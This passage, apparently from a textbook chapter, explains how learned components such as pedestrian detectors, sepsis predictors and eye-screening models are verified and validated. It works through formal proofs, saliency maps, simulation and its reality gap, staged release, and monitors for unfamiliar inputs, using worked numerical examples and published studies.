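The engineers would much rather prove that the detector finds every pedestrian within 50 metres. X would then be the set of all images that show such a pedestrian, and nobody can define that set in pixel values. If someone could, a learned detector would hardly be needed, because a program could check whether an image belongs to the set. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) make the same point in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* when they ask what the specification would be for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects.

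Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead of the learned component. "The car keeps a minimum distance from any object while moving" is easy to state precisely. But to prove it, a program also needs a model of the environment, including how the street, the light and the people produce the camera's images, and that model is hard to specify. The researchers acknowledge that for a car in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list all the relevant variables. If the model allows too much, such as pedestrians who jump ten metres sideways, the program reports collisions that could never happen.

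One approach is to state the assumptions about the environment on which a proof depends and have the car monitor them while driving. For a car driving in town, one assumption might be that no pedestrian moves faster than 15 km/h. The car can check this only for pedestrians it has detected, so a monitor that relies on the same detector can't reveal the pedestrians the detector misses.

Another approach uses a second neural network to define X. In a competition benchmark, an image generator takes a distance and four numbers that vary the scene, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance ahead. A tool then tries to prove that a network which estimates distances from images is roughly right for every picture generated from a small range of these settings. The winning tool proved 8 of the 21 such claims, refuted 12 and left one unsolved. These properties are closer to what engineers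 want to know, because they concern vehicles and distances instead of colour values. But a proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover fog if the generator never draws a vehicle in fog.

Proofs are more useful for components whose inputs have a direct meaning. The aircraft-parts benchmark in the table includes monotonicity properties, which require a part's estimated remaining life to rise or fall as expected when certain measurements change. If the town car used a small network to set brake pressure from distance, speed and road wetness, its engineers could write a real requirement as a formula and possibly prove it for every combination of the three inputs.

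### Rounding errors and faulty tools

A property proved for exact arithmetic may not hold on a computer that rounds numbers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact output, from practical soundness, which concerns the output that the deployed computer calculates. They built networks that detect the order or precision of a computer's calculations and change their behavior accordingly. Every verification tool they tested gave wrong results for these networks. Ordinary networks aren't designed to do this, so the experiments don't measure how often rounding invalidates a proof in practice. They do show that proving a property of the exact function doesn't guarantee that the deployed network has it.

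As with semantics preservation, a margin helps. If a tool proves that the trained detector's confidence is at least 0.52 and the threshold is 0.50, the car will still report the pedestrian as long as the converted model's confidence never differs from the trained model's by more than 0.02. The engineers would also have to prove that limit for every input in X.

Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. The output of the small network above never exceeds 1. If a tool may exceed the input range by 0.0001, it can return x₁ = 1.0001 and x₂ = 0 as a counterexample to this true claim, because the output is then 1.0001. Earlier competitions accepted such counterexamples, so two contradictory verdicts could both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required inputs to lie strictly within the stated range. They still gave points for counterexamples whose output fell short of the required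 violation by up to 0.0001, but no longer used them to penalise a tool that had claimed a proof.

The tools themselves contain faults. Eight of the thirteen, even α,β-CROWN with one, gave answers that the organisers counted as incorrect, though most of Agate's 955 penalties came from a late bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples. SobolBox searches for extreme outputs instead of calculating guaranteed bounds, and its developer describes its claims that a property holds as "high-confidence but unsound". It was right about all 32 networks in one two-input benchmark and wrong on two of the 21 image-generator tasks.

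The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer tasks, while the next best tool reported 123. The result could reflect a breakthrough or a fault in ACT. The benchmark's designers warn that it may not expose unsound tools, because they removed most tasks with counterexamples. ACT also received ten penalties elsewhere. Engineers should therefore want a second tool to confirm such a result.

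A better safeguard would be a proof whose steps a simple, separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues list this as a long-term goal for the competition. Such proofs would be especially useful for tools like Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with the AI programming assistant Claude Code. Vibecheck came second and received no penalties, but the competition only tests the tools, so this result does not prove that Vibecheck is correct.

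### What the model relies on

Another kind of analysis estimates which parts of an input led to an output. An attribution map, also called a saliency map, marks each pixel according to its estimated influence. Engineers can use these maps to look for shortcut learning. If the map for a detected pedestrian highlights the zebra crossing instead of the person, the detector may be relying on the crossing.

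A common way to calculate an input's influence is to multiply its value by the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly. In the small network, with x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, the output is x₁ − x₂ = 0.5, so this method assigns an influence of 0.8 to x₁ and −0.3 to x₂.

SHAP, another widely used method, is based on a rule from game theory. It starts from a baseline, which here sets both inputs to 0, adds the inputs one at a time, and averages each input's effect over all possible orders:

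| Order | Effect of x₁ | Effect of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ first, then x₂ | +0.8 | −0.3 |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0 |

According to one method, x₂ lowered the output by 0.3, while according to the other it contributed nothing. Both calculations are correct, and both sets of contributions add up to 0.5. They differ because there is more than one reasonable way to define how much x₂ contributed. An engineer reading a map therefore needs to know which method and baseline produced it.

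In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether the maps are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the network uses. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change. Maps from simple gradients did change, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular method that produces sharp pictures, stayed much the same even after the researchers randomised the upper layers. Such maps mostly trace edges in the image, and a person may find them convincing because the edges outline the object.

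In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues tested methods that rate how important each pixel is to a network's output. They removed the pixels rated most important, retrained the network on the altered images and measured how far its accuracy fell. They retrained it because a network may fail on images with missing pixels simply because it has never seen any. If the ratings were good, removing those pixels should have reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. For several common methods it did not, although some variants that combine many importance maps of the same image did better.

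If a saliency map shows the town car's pedestrian detector responding to the zebra crossing, engineers have good reason to edit the crossing out of some photographs and check whether the detector still works. A map that highlights the pedestrian is weak evidence that the detector relies on the pedestrian, because the method might highlight the same outline for a network with random weights.

### The ISO/IEC specification

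The draft ISO/IEC 42119-3 covers both proofs and attribution maps. It applies to any organisation that develops, deploys or uses AI systems, and it describes three groups of methods that complement testing: formal methods, simulation and evaluation. It therefore uses "analysis" more broadly than the usual sense of reasoning about an item without running it. Evaluation includes saliency maps, SHAP, cross-validation and user acceptance testing. An annex covers how to judge the quality of explanations. The draft gives guidance on choosing among the methods but does not prescribe one for all systems.

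The document has been slow to reach publication. National standards bodies voted on the draft between July and September 2025, and it went back to the committee in October. ISO/IEC registered a second draft for formal approval on 6 February 2026. In August 2026, the US standards institute's online shop still listed ISO/IEC's 2026 draft as the most recent version.

If a tool can neither prove nor refute a property, the draft suggests strengthening the precondition, the postcondition or both. This advice needs care because a stronger precondition makes the set X smaller. Suppose a tool can't prove that the town car's brake network responds correctly on all roads, and the engineers limit X to dry roads so that the proof succeeds. The proof is valid, but it covers only dry roads, so the engineers need other evidence for wet ones.

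### Why a proof verifies but does not validate

Suppose a proof also covers wet roads and shows that, for every distance, speed and degree of wetness in the operating domain, the brake network orders full braking when a collision is less than 2 seconds away. This is stronger verification than any test could give, because it leaves no combination unchecked. But the requirement still doesn't state when braking may end, a gap the engineers found by running the requirement as a program. The proof can't reveal this gap, since a network that releases the brakes too early still satisfies the formula.

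X and Y come from the requirement, and proving the formula does not show that they are the right sets. If X omits wet roads, or Y permits braking to end too soon, the tool can still prove the formula without revealing the mistake. Finding such mistakes requires validation, which means comparing both sets with the streets where the car will drive and with what people there need from it.

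## Simulation before and alongside physical tests

Engineers can start comparing the town car's requirements with street conditions long before there is a car to drive. They simulate a street with a pedestrian and run the car, or a model of it, towards her. The conclusions they can draw depend on which parts of the run are real.

### What is real in each loop

In a driving simulation, each step affects the next. If the car brakes, the camera's next image shows the pedestrian from further away than it otherwise would. Engineers call this a closed loop. Recorded film can't provide it, because a car that didn't brake during filming keeps approaching the pedestrian whatever the braking software decides. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies and notes that fixed-input and closed-loop tests can differ in which inputs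 cause failures.

Engineers name each kind of loop after what they put into it. The table shows how the town car's team might use them.

| Loop | Real | Modelled | Place on the V | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Nothing from the finished car | Braking logic, detector, car, street | Left side, during design | Is a threshold of 2 seconds early enough? |
| Software-in-the-loop | Trained detector and braking code | Car's computer, camera, brakes, street | From the tip to the integration test | Does the detector find people in time for the braking code? |
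| Hardware-in-the-loop | The same software on the car's own computer | Usually the camera images, brakes and street | Integration test | Does the brake command arrive within 0.3 seconds? |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | A complete car on a test track | Some or all of the surroundings | Integration and system tests | Does the car stop on a wet surface? |

The engineers can do a model-in-the-loop run without a trained detector by using a stand-in that misses 7 percent of images at random, and later one whose misses cluster.

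A mixed-reality test is a variant of vehicle-in-the-loop testing. The car's real camera films the track and a program inserts a virtual pedestrian into the images, so nobody has to stand in front of the car.

Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that these labels do not fully specify which parts of a set-up are real. On one hardware-in-the-loop bench, the camera might film a screen, while on another the computer receives images directly. Only the bench with the camera would reveal a fault in the lens. The researchers therefore describe each set-up by six parts: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensing, the vehicle's estimate of its own position, its movement, and its computer and software.

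### Whether a simulation is a test

The ISO/IEC draft on verification and validation methods treats simulation as a group of methods separate from testing. Paleyes and colleagues list simulation under test-based verification. Seshia and colleagues count some simulation as formal verification, because chip designers write a requirement as a formula and run simulations that look for violations. Formal verification in this broad sense doesn't imply a proof, since the simulations may miss a violation.

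Engineers can resolve most of the disagreement by asking which components are actually running. In a software-in-the-loop run, the trained detector and the braking code process inputs and return outputs, so the run tests both. The brakes and tyres exist only as equations, so for them the same run is analysis, which calculates what they would do if the equations are right. A model-in-the-loop run, such as a simulation of the braking diagrams used in model-based design, tests only the design.

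A simulated run can also have every element of a test. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) uses a definition of a test with four elements: a statement about the item, a measure that puts it into numbers, a scenario, and a reference that gives the ideal result. A simulator can supply the reference from its record of where every pedestrian is, as it did for SMIRK's labels. On a real street, the reference has to come from labellers or a second, more accurate measuring system.

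### One scenario from description to impact speed

Suppose the engineers simulate a woman in a dark coat who steps out from behind a parked van on a wet street at night and stops in the car's path. They set the car's speed to 50 km/h, the distance at which she comes into view to 25 metres, and the maximum deceleration on the wet road to 5 metres per second squared. They also set the brightness of her coat and of the street lamps.

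The simulator calculates the first camera image and passes it to the trained detector. The detector returns a rectangle around the woman with a confidence of 0.31, which is below the threshold of 0.50, so the software does not report her. A tenth of a second later the car is 1.4 metres closer, and the confidence is 0.44. In the third image it reaches 0.62. The braking software calculates that the collision is less than 2 seconds away and triggers full braking, which takes effect 0.3 seconds later. This corrected version of the software keeps the brakes on until the car has stopped. The simulator then calculates the car's new speed and position for each further image until the car stops or hits her.

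The two missed images cost 0.2 seconds, so 0.5 seconds pass between her appearance and full braking. If v is the initial speed, a the deceleration, d the distance and t this delay, the impact speed is

√(v² − 2a(d − v·t)) = √(13.89² − 2 × 5 × (25 − 13.89 × 0.5)) ≈ 3.5 m/s

or about 13 km/h. The table shows the result for other numbers of missed images, and for a more slippery road.

| Images missed at the start | Deceleration 5 m/s² | Deceleration 4 m/s² |
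|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stops 1.5 m short | Hits her at 18 km/h |
| 1 | Stops 0.2 m short | 22 km/h |
| 2 | 13 km/h | 25 km/h |
| 3 | 18 km/h | 28 km/h |
| 5 | 26 km/h | 33 km/h |
| 10 | 40 km/h | 42 km/h |

None of these collisions violates the vehicle requirement, which begins at 40 metres, but the table helps with validation. Engineers choosing a maximum impact speed can see how well the detector would have to perform to meet each limit and how much this depends on the road.

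### Searching for failures

The engineers could now try every combination of distance, car speed, walking speed, coat brightness and lighting. With ten values for each, that takes 100,000 runs. A search program needs fewer. It might run 100 random combinations, keep the ten with the worst results, change their values slightly, run the new combinations and repeat. Runs without a collision can also guide the search, because a car that stops 0.2 metres from the pedestrian is closer to failure than one that stops 1.5 metres away.

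Some of the collisions it finds will be unavoidable, such as those where the woman appears five metres ahead. To filter these out, the engineers can repeat each run with her true position passed straight to the braking software. If the car now stops, the detector was at fault.

Suppose the search makes 2,000 runs and ends with 300 collisions, mostly involving grey coats under weak lamps. The developers now know which images to collect, but they can't conclude that the car hits 15 percent of pedestrians, because this search, like an adversarial search on single images, gives no failure rate. Seshia and colleagues point out that, besides single inputs that cause a failure, developers need generated examples that are realistic as a group and follow a stated distribution.

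### Estimating how often a rare failure occurs

To estimate a frequency, the engineers draw each scenario at random, with every condition as common as they believe it to be in town. If a collision has probability p and they make N independent runs, the relative error of their estimate (its standard deviation divided by p) is about

1 / √(N · p)

Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million event with a relative error of 10 percent requires N · p = 100, or 100 million runs. At ten seconds of computing per run, one computer would need almost 32 years.

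Importance sampling reduces the work by making the event more common in the simulator and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose the simulated car hits a pedestrian only where a street lamp has failed. The engineers assume this is the case in one encounter in 2,000, and one in 500 of those encounters ends in a collision. Multiplying the two gives one in a million. The engineers now switch off the lamp in half of all runs, which makes collisions 1,000 times as frequent, and count each collision as only 1/1,000 of one. With this constant weight they need about 100 collisions, as before, but at one collision per 1,000 runs they get them from about 100,000 runs. The computer finishes in less than 12 days, and the estimate is

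(100 × 1/1,000) / 100,000 = 1 in a million

The gain depends on knowing where the collisions happen. The engineers keep the lamp on in the other half of the runs in case they are wrong about this. Working lamps are less common in these runs than in town, so a collision under a working lamp has a weight of about 2. A single collision of this kind would raise the estimate from 1 in a million to about 21 in a million, and the engineers would need many more runs to find out whether it was a fluke.

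Both estimates, from 100 million plain runs and from 100,000 weighted ones, hold only for the distribution assumed in the simulator. If lamps in the real town fail ten times as often, the real collision rate is about ten times higher, and more runs of the same simulator will not reveal the error. The same applies if real images of dark streets are harder for the detector than simulated ones.

### Verifying and validating the simulator

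Engineers can verify a simulator by comparing its results with hand calculations. For example, a simulated car that brakes from 50 km/h at 5 metres per second squared should stop after 19.3 metres. They can also repeat a run with the same settings to check that the results match. Some simulators give different results each time, which makes them harder to compare with reality.

Validation compares the simulator with the real world. Paleyes and colleagues mention that friction is hard to model, and the impact-speed table shows why errors in it matter. If the road allows a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared and the simulator assumes 5, the simulated car stops in time but the real one hits the woman at 18 km/h, even if the detector misses nothing.

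Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two ways in which the gap between simulation and reality can mislead. The simulator creates false confidence if it hides failures that occur in reality, and false alarms if it shows failures that don't. They suggest running the same scenarios in both settings and reporting all four combinations of results. For 100 scenarios with a dummy on a proving ground, the town car's engineers might get this:

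| | Real car stops | Real car hits the dummy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car stops | 80 | 6 |
| Simulated car hits the dummy | 9 | 5 |

The simulator predicted only 5 of the 11 real collisions. Its results agreed with the physical tests in 85 scenarios, but a program that always predicted a stop would have agreed in 89.

Of the 235 studies in the review, only 34 compared safety outcomes such as collisions. Others used measures less directly relevant to safety: 107 compared sensor data or detections, and 96 compared driving behaviour. More realistic images may leave the car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can change a result near a threshold. In the example with the woman, a delay of a tenth of a second turns a stop 0.2 metres short into a collision at 13 km/h. Using several simulators doesn't remove the problem because, like several detectors, they may share the same errors.

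Even an imperfect simulator can improve an estimate if engineers know how far it is off. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe a method called Sim2Val that uses paired real and simulated measurements to correct the simulator's error. In a simple version, engineers pick 50 of 10,000 simulated scenarios at random and repeat them with a real car. In those 50 scenarios, the real car stops 3.0 metres short on average and the simulated car 3.4 metres, a difference of 0.4 metres. If the simulated average over all 10,000 is 3.9 metres, subtracting that difference gives a corrected estimate of 3.5 metres. The more closely the paired results rise and fall together, the more the simulated data improve the estimate.

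A simulator also consists of several models, and checking each one alone isn't enough. When a real car brakes hard, its nose dips and the camera tilts towards the road. The brake model and the camera model may both be accurate, but if the tilt isn't passed to the camera model, every image after braking starts is wrong. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) compares five frameworks for judging simulations and finds that all of them assess standalone models, leaving open how to judge models combined in a simulator.

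### A small car in four settings

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small robot car around indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the drives in a simulator, in vehicle-in-the-loop tests and in mixed reality. They used two driving systems. One was a neural network, trained on nearly 180,000 examples from real laps, that turned camera images directly into driving commands. The other found obstacles with a laser-based depth sensor and a conventional program, then planned a path around them.

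On an easy course, both systems completed every run in every setting. The table shows how many runs failed in the harder conditions, where failure means a collision or leaving the track.

| System and course | Real track | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, same course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
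| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

The simulator produced false alarms for the camera system on the bend, but made the same system look more reliable than it was in the unfamiliar room. A single correction factor therefore couldn't have fixed the simulator's results, even for one driving system.

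To find out why the depth-sensor system failed, the team gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The planner then completed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones, so the failures came from sensing, which was easier in the simulator than in reality.

The numbers of runs are small. If the depth-sensor system's four failures had fallen at random among its eight real and eight simulated runs, the chance of all four being in the real runs would have been about 1 in 26. The chance of all five of the camera system's failures on the bend being in simulation would have been 1 in 252, which is much stronger evidence of a difference.

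Vehicle-in-the-loop tests reproduced the real car's steering and distance travelled far better than the simulator did, but the simulator was closer on braking distance. The real car stopped in 18 centimetres. The simulated distance was about 2 centimetres too short, and the vehicle-in-the-loop distance was 5 centimetres too long. The simulator's closer match may be partly luck, because the simulated car's speed before braking differed from the real car's by about a third.

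Mixed reality came closest to the real results overall. On a scale where 1 means identical images, its pictures of obstacles scored 0.93 for similarity to real ones, compared with 0.21 for fully simulated pictures. However, most of each mixed image is real by design. The inserted objects matched the real ones less well. With two obstacles 160 centimetres away, the overlap between their real and inserted outlines was only 0.29. In a mixed-reality test of the town car, the artificial part would be the pedestrian the detector has to recognise.

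The researchers caution that their simulator was not fully photorealistic, which may have widened the gap, and that results from a small car may not transfer to full-size ones. They expect industrial simulators to have similar problems, though to a different degree. For sensing, Hoss and colleagues conclude that simulation can greatly reduce road testing of parts that are mostly software, but that real tests remain crucial where sensors interact with the environment.

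### Generated streets and traffic

Building virtual streets by hand is slow, so developers increasingly use learned models to produce part of the simulation. In the 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 41 of the 179 studies that tried to narrow the gap used generated content. Fourteen used diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image or a traffic scene step by step. Twelve used pairs of competing networks, mostly to make camera images look more realistic. Six used neural rendering, which reconstructs a scene from recordings and can show it from new viewpoints.

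Developers can also generate test scenarios automatically. *Toward a Full-Stack Co-Simulation Platform for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Bi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolchain that creates them from real-world data and runs them with a simulated vehicle and the Apollo driving software. The paper supports the toolchain's effectiveness with simulation results, which can show that the tools work together but not that a real car would behave the same way.

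Generated images can weaken one of the simulator's main advantages, its exact record of what each image shows. Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025) note that generative methods still produce artifacts and invented details. If a generator makes a dark street more realistic but blurs the woman's coat into the shadows, the simulator still records a pedestrian whom no detector could find. The town car's summer recordings contain no low sun, so a generator trained only on them probably wouldn't produce it either.

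The usual measures don't show whether such images are good enough for testing. Eighteen studies in the review measured how closely the overall statistics of artificial images match those of real ones. A generator can score well on this and still produce pedestrians that are slightly easier to detect than real ones. The review counts techniques without ranking them, and it warns against reading the counts as evidence of effectiveness. The town car's engineers would have to run the detector on matched real and generated scenes and compare which pedestrians it misses.

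### What regulators ask of simulated evidence

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted an international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as number 185, covering vehicles that include cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles. The town car has a driver, so the regulation wouldn't apply to its emergency braking, but it shows the conditions under which regulators accept simulation.

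According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must ensure that test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria. A related proposal for a global technical regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires track and real-world testing as well as virtual testing, along with a safety case and monitoring after the vehicles enter service.

The European Union's own rules for vehicles that drive without human intervention include assessing the credibility of virtual tools. According to *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*, the rules set requirements for the team's experience, for proof and for traceable documentation, but are general and qualitative. Lambertenghi and colleagues likewise call for measurable criteria that state which differences from reality are acceptable for each claim. For instance, a manufacturer claiming that its car stops on wet roads would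 then have to state how far simulated and measured stopping distances may differ, and show that a difference of that size wouldn't change the verdict.

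## Validating the whole system in its setting of use

Suppose the finished town car stops so reliably for pedestrians that, after a few weeks, some owners start reading messages while driving. These drivers no longer slow down when children are playing between parked cars, and at that speed no braking system can stop in time for a child who runs out 12 metres ahead. More children might be hurt than before, even though the car still meets every requirement. Testing the detector or the brakes could not have revealed this, because the owners' habits are not an input to either.

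Validating the whole system means checking whether its users get a safe and useful result in the setting where they use it. Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Literature Review of Validation Methods for AI Systems*, examined 90 papers on practical AI systems. They found four kinds of validation method: trials, simulation, expert opinion and checks centred on the model. All four were fairly common, but few papers reported any checks after deployment.

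### Trials, shadow mode and staged release

In a vehicle-level trial, ordinary drivers use the complete car. To find out whether emergency braking helps them, the town car's engineers could switch it on in a randomly chosen half of the cars and compare injuries and near misses between the two groups. Medical researchers similarly distinguish accuracy studies, which compare a system's outputs with the correct diagnoses, from outcome trials, which compare patients treated with and without the system.

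In shadow mode, the system runs in real traffic but has no control over the car. Suppose 200 cars driven in town record 100,000 hours this way. The software would have braked hard 40 times when the driver did not, and reviewers judge 36 of these to be false alarms. The drivers braked hard for a pedestrian 90 times, and the software would have done so in 81 of those cases. Reviewers watch only the disagreements, so they never see a pedestrian whom both the driver and the software overlooked. Shadow mode also can't show how the driver of the car behind reacts to a sudden stop, or whether owners become careless.

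In a staged release, the engineers switch the system on for a few supervised users and add more only if the results meet criteria they set beforehand. They continue monitoring after the general release because rare events may not occur in any trial and the setting can change.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US supplier of hospital record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic based it on more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than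 one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model by 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside evaluation, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They analysed 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays. About one in eight of these, 843, involved sepsis, and the model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. In 183 of the cases it caught, clinicians had not given antibiotics in time, so a doctor would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whom the alert might have helped.

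Epic's figures and Michigan's can both be right because they use different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the co-author Karandeep Singh explains that Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Epic had thus verified that the model could predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The model met Epic's definition, but that definition failed validation because hospitals needed a warning of sepsis that nobody had noticed yet.

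Other hospitals found similar weaknesses. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with 922,754 patients and found an AUC of 0.65. The AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across sites, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients.

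In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital can adjust to its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems after it went into use. They compared the sites at the score threshold that catches 60 percent of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded |
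|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, but the thresholds differ so much that no hospital can safely copy another's. The last column also matters because the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count, following Epic's advice not to use a score from that hour without one. Counting these patients as missed lowers the 60 percent at Michigan to 0.60 × 0.699, or about 42 percent.

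When a system is evaluated in use, its alerts can also affect the outcome they are judged against, which a test on old records avoids. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis depends partly on those orders, so the alert can raise its own chance of being counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. They ran the old version silently for comparison, but could not run both that way because the hospitals relied on alerts for patient care. They did not examine whether the new version saves lives.

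### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's model for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, performed much better in testing before it reached patients. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Raumviboonsuk, Chotcomwongse and colleagues, 2019) reports a test on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. The model missed far fewer cases than the human graders and gave slightly more false alarms. However, all the photographs were clear enough to grade.

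Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images away, and results could take ten weeks. A deep learning system could in principle return a result in under ten minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses who used the system at eleven clinics (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). The researchers visited the clinics regularly over eight months (Beede, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, 2020).

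The model was designed to reject images too poor to assess reliably. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that it rejected more than a fifth of the images taken in busy, often badly lit clinics. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist on another day, which could mean a long journey and lost wages, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. The images also had to be uploaded for processing, and one nurse said a slow connection had limited her clinic to ten patients in two hours.

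The earlier test had verified the model's accuracy on gradable images. The service around the model, which automatically referred patients with ungradable images, failed validation. During the study, the team changed this rule so that eye specialists first reviewed the rejected images together with the patient's records. This did not require changing the model's weights.

A larger study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), supported the accuracy claim. It followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The model detected 91.4 percent of the cases that threatened sight, compared with 84.8 percent for the specialists who checked every image as a precaution. Both gave about the same share of false alarms. Rejection remained a problem. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that 8 to 39 percent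 of images were rejected.

The model has since gone into wider use. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) checked a random sample of 4,537 of the more than 600,000 patients the model had screened. The model detected 97.0 percent of severe cases and correctly cleared 96.4 percent of the other patients. It graded the severe cases it missed as moderate, so none counted as a clinically important miss. In February 2025, Google and its Thai partner Perceptra announced plans for about a million free screenings in Thailand over ten years.

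These results don't apply to other products. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* compares several systems in India, whose sensitivities ranged from 60 to 98 percent and specificities from 14 to 96 percent. Accurate screening prevents blindness only if patients then receive treatment, and *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* notes that most of the evidence for such systems concerns diagnostic accuracy rather than patient outcomes.

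### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

The Thai system's image check is a simple run-time monitor, a program that watches a learned component in use and raises an alarm when its output may be unreliable. Another kind is the novelty detector, which looks for unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes three situations, using the example of a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign lies outside the detector's operating domain. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. A third sign may be in the data, but the model has failed to learn it. The respective remedies are to restrict where the car drives, collect more data, and change the training. A monitor that only compares images with the training data could easily overlook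 the third case, because the image looks familiar.

To set a threshold, engineers compute unfamiliarity scores for both ordinary images and unfamiliar ones kept out of training. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 on the town car's streets involves something unfamiliar. The table shows the expected results of using two different thresholds over 100,000 encounters.

| Threshold | Unfamiliar encounters flagged | Unfamiliar encounters missed | False alarms |
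|---|---|---|---|
| Low (flags 95% of unfamiliar and 5% of ordinary encounters) | 95 | 5 | 4,995 |
| High (flags 70% and 0.5%) | 70 | 30 | about 500 |

With the low threshold, only about 2 percent of alarms are genuine. This is acceptable if an alarm just saves the recording for the engineers, but not if it slows the car. The engineers can use the low threshold for recording and the high one for slowing the car, as long as future novelties resemble the held-back ones.

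Results from medicine show how much the response to an alarm matters. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, the eye-screening product IDx-DR gave no result for 438 of 1,716 patients because it could not analyse their images. A second product, RetCAD, advised excluding eyes of 120 patients because of poor images but still returned a score. Withholding results leaves more patients without an answer, while returning a score despite poor images risks a nurse relying on a bad one. Epic's first-hour rule, as evaluated in 2026, similarly avoids unreliable scores but leaves up to 30 percent of sepsis cases without a score.

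Hodge and colleagues argue that a safety case needs evidence that the system will remain safe throughout its time in service. A monitor can supply some of this evidence by showing when a design assumption no longer holds. The monitor needs an update strategy that states what the system does immediately after an alarm, who assesses the alarm and how the developers correct the cause. Hodge and colleagues describe their review as the first comprehensive one on this use of monitors, so engineers have little established practice to follow.

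### Known and unknown hazards under ISO 21448

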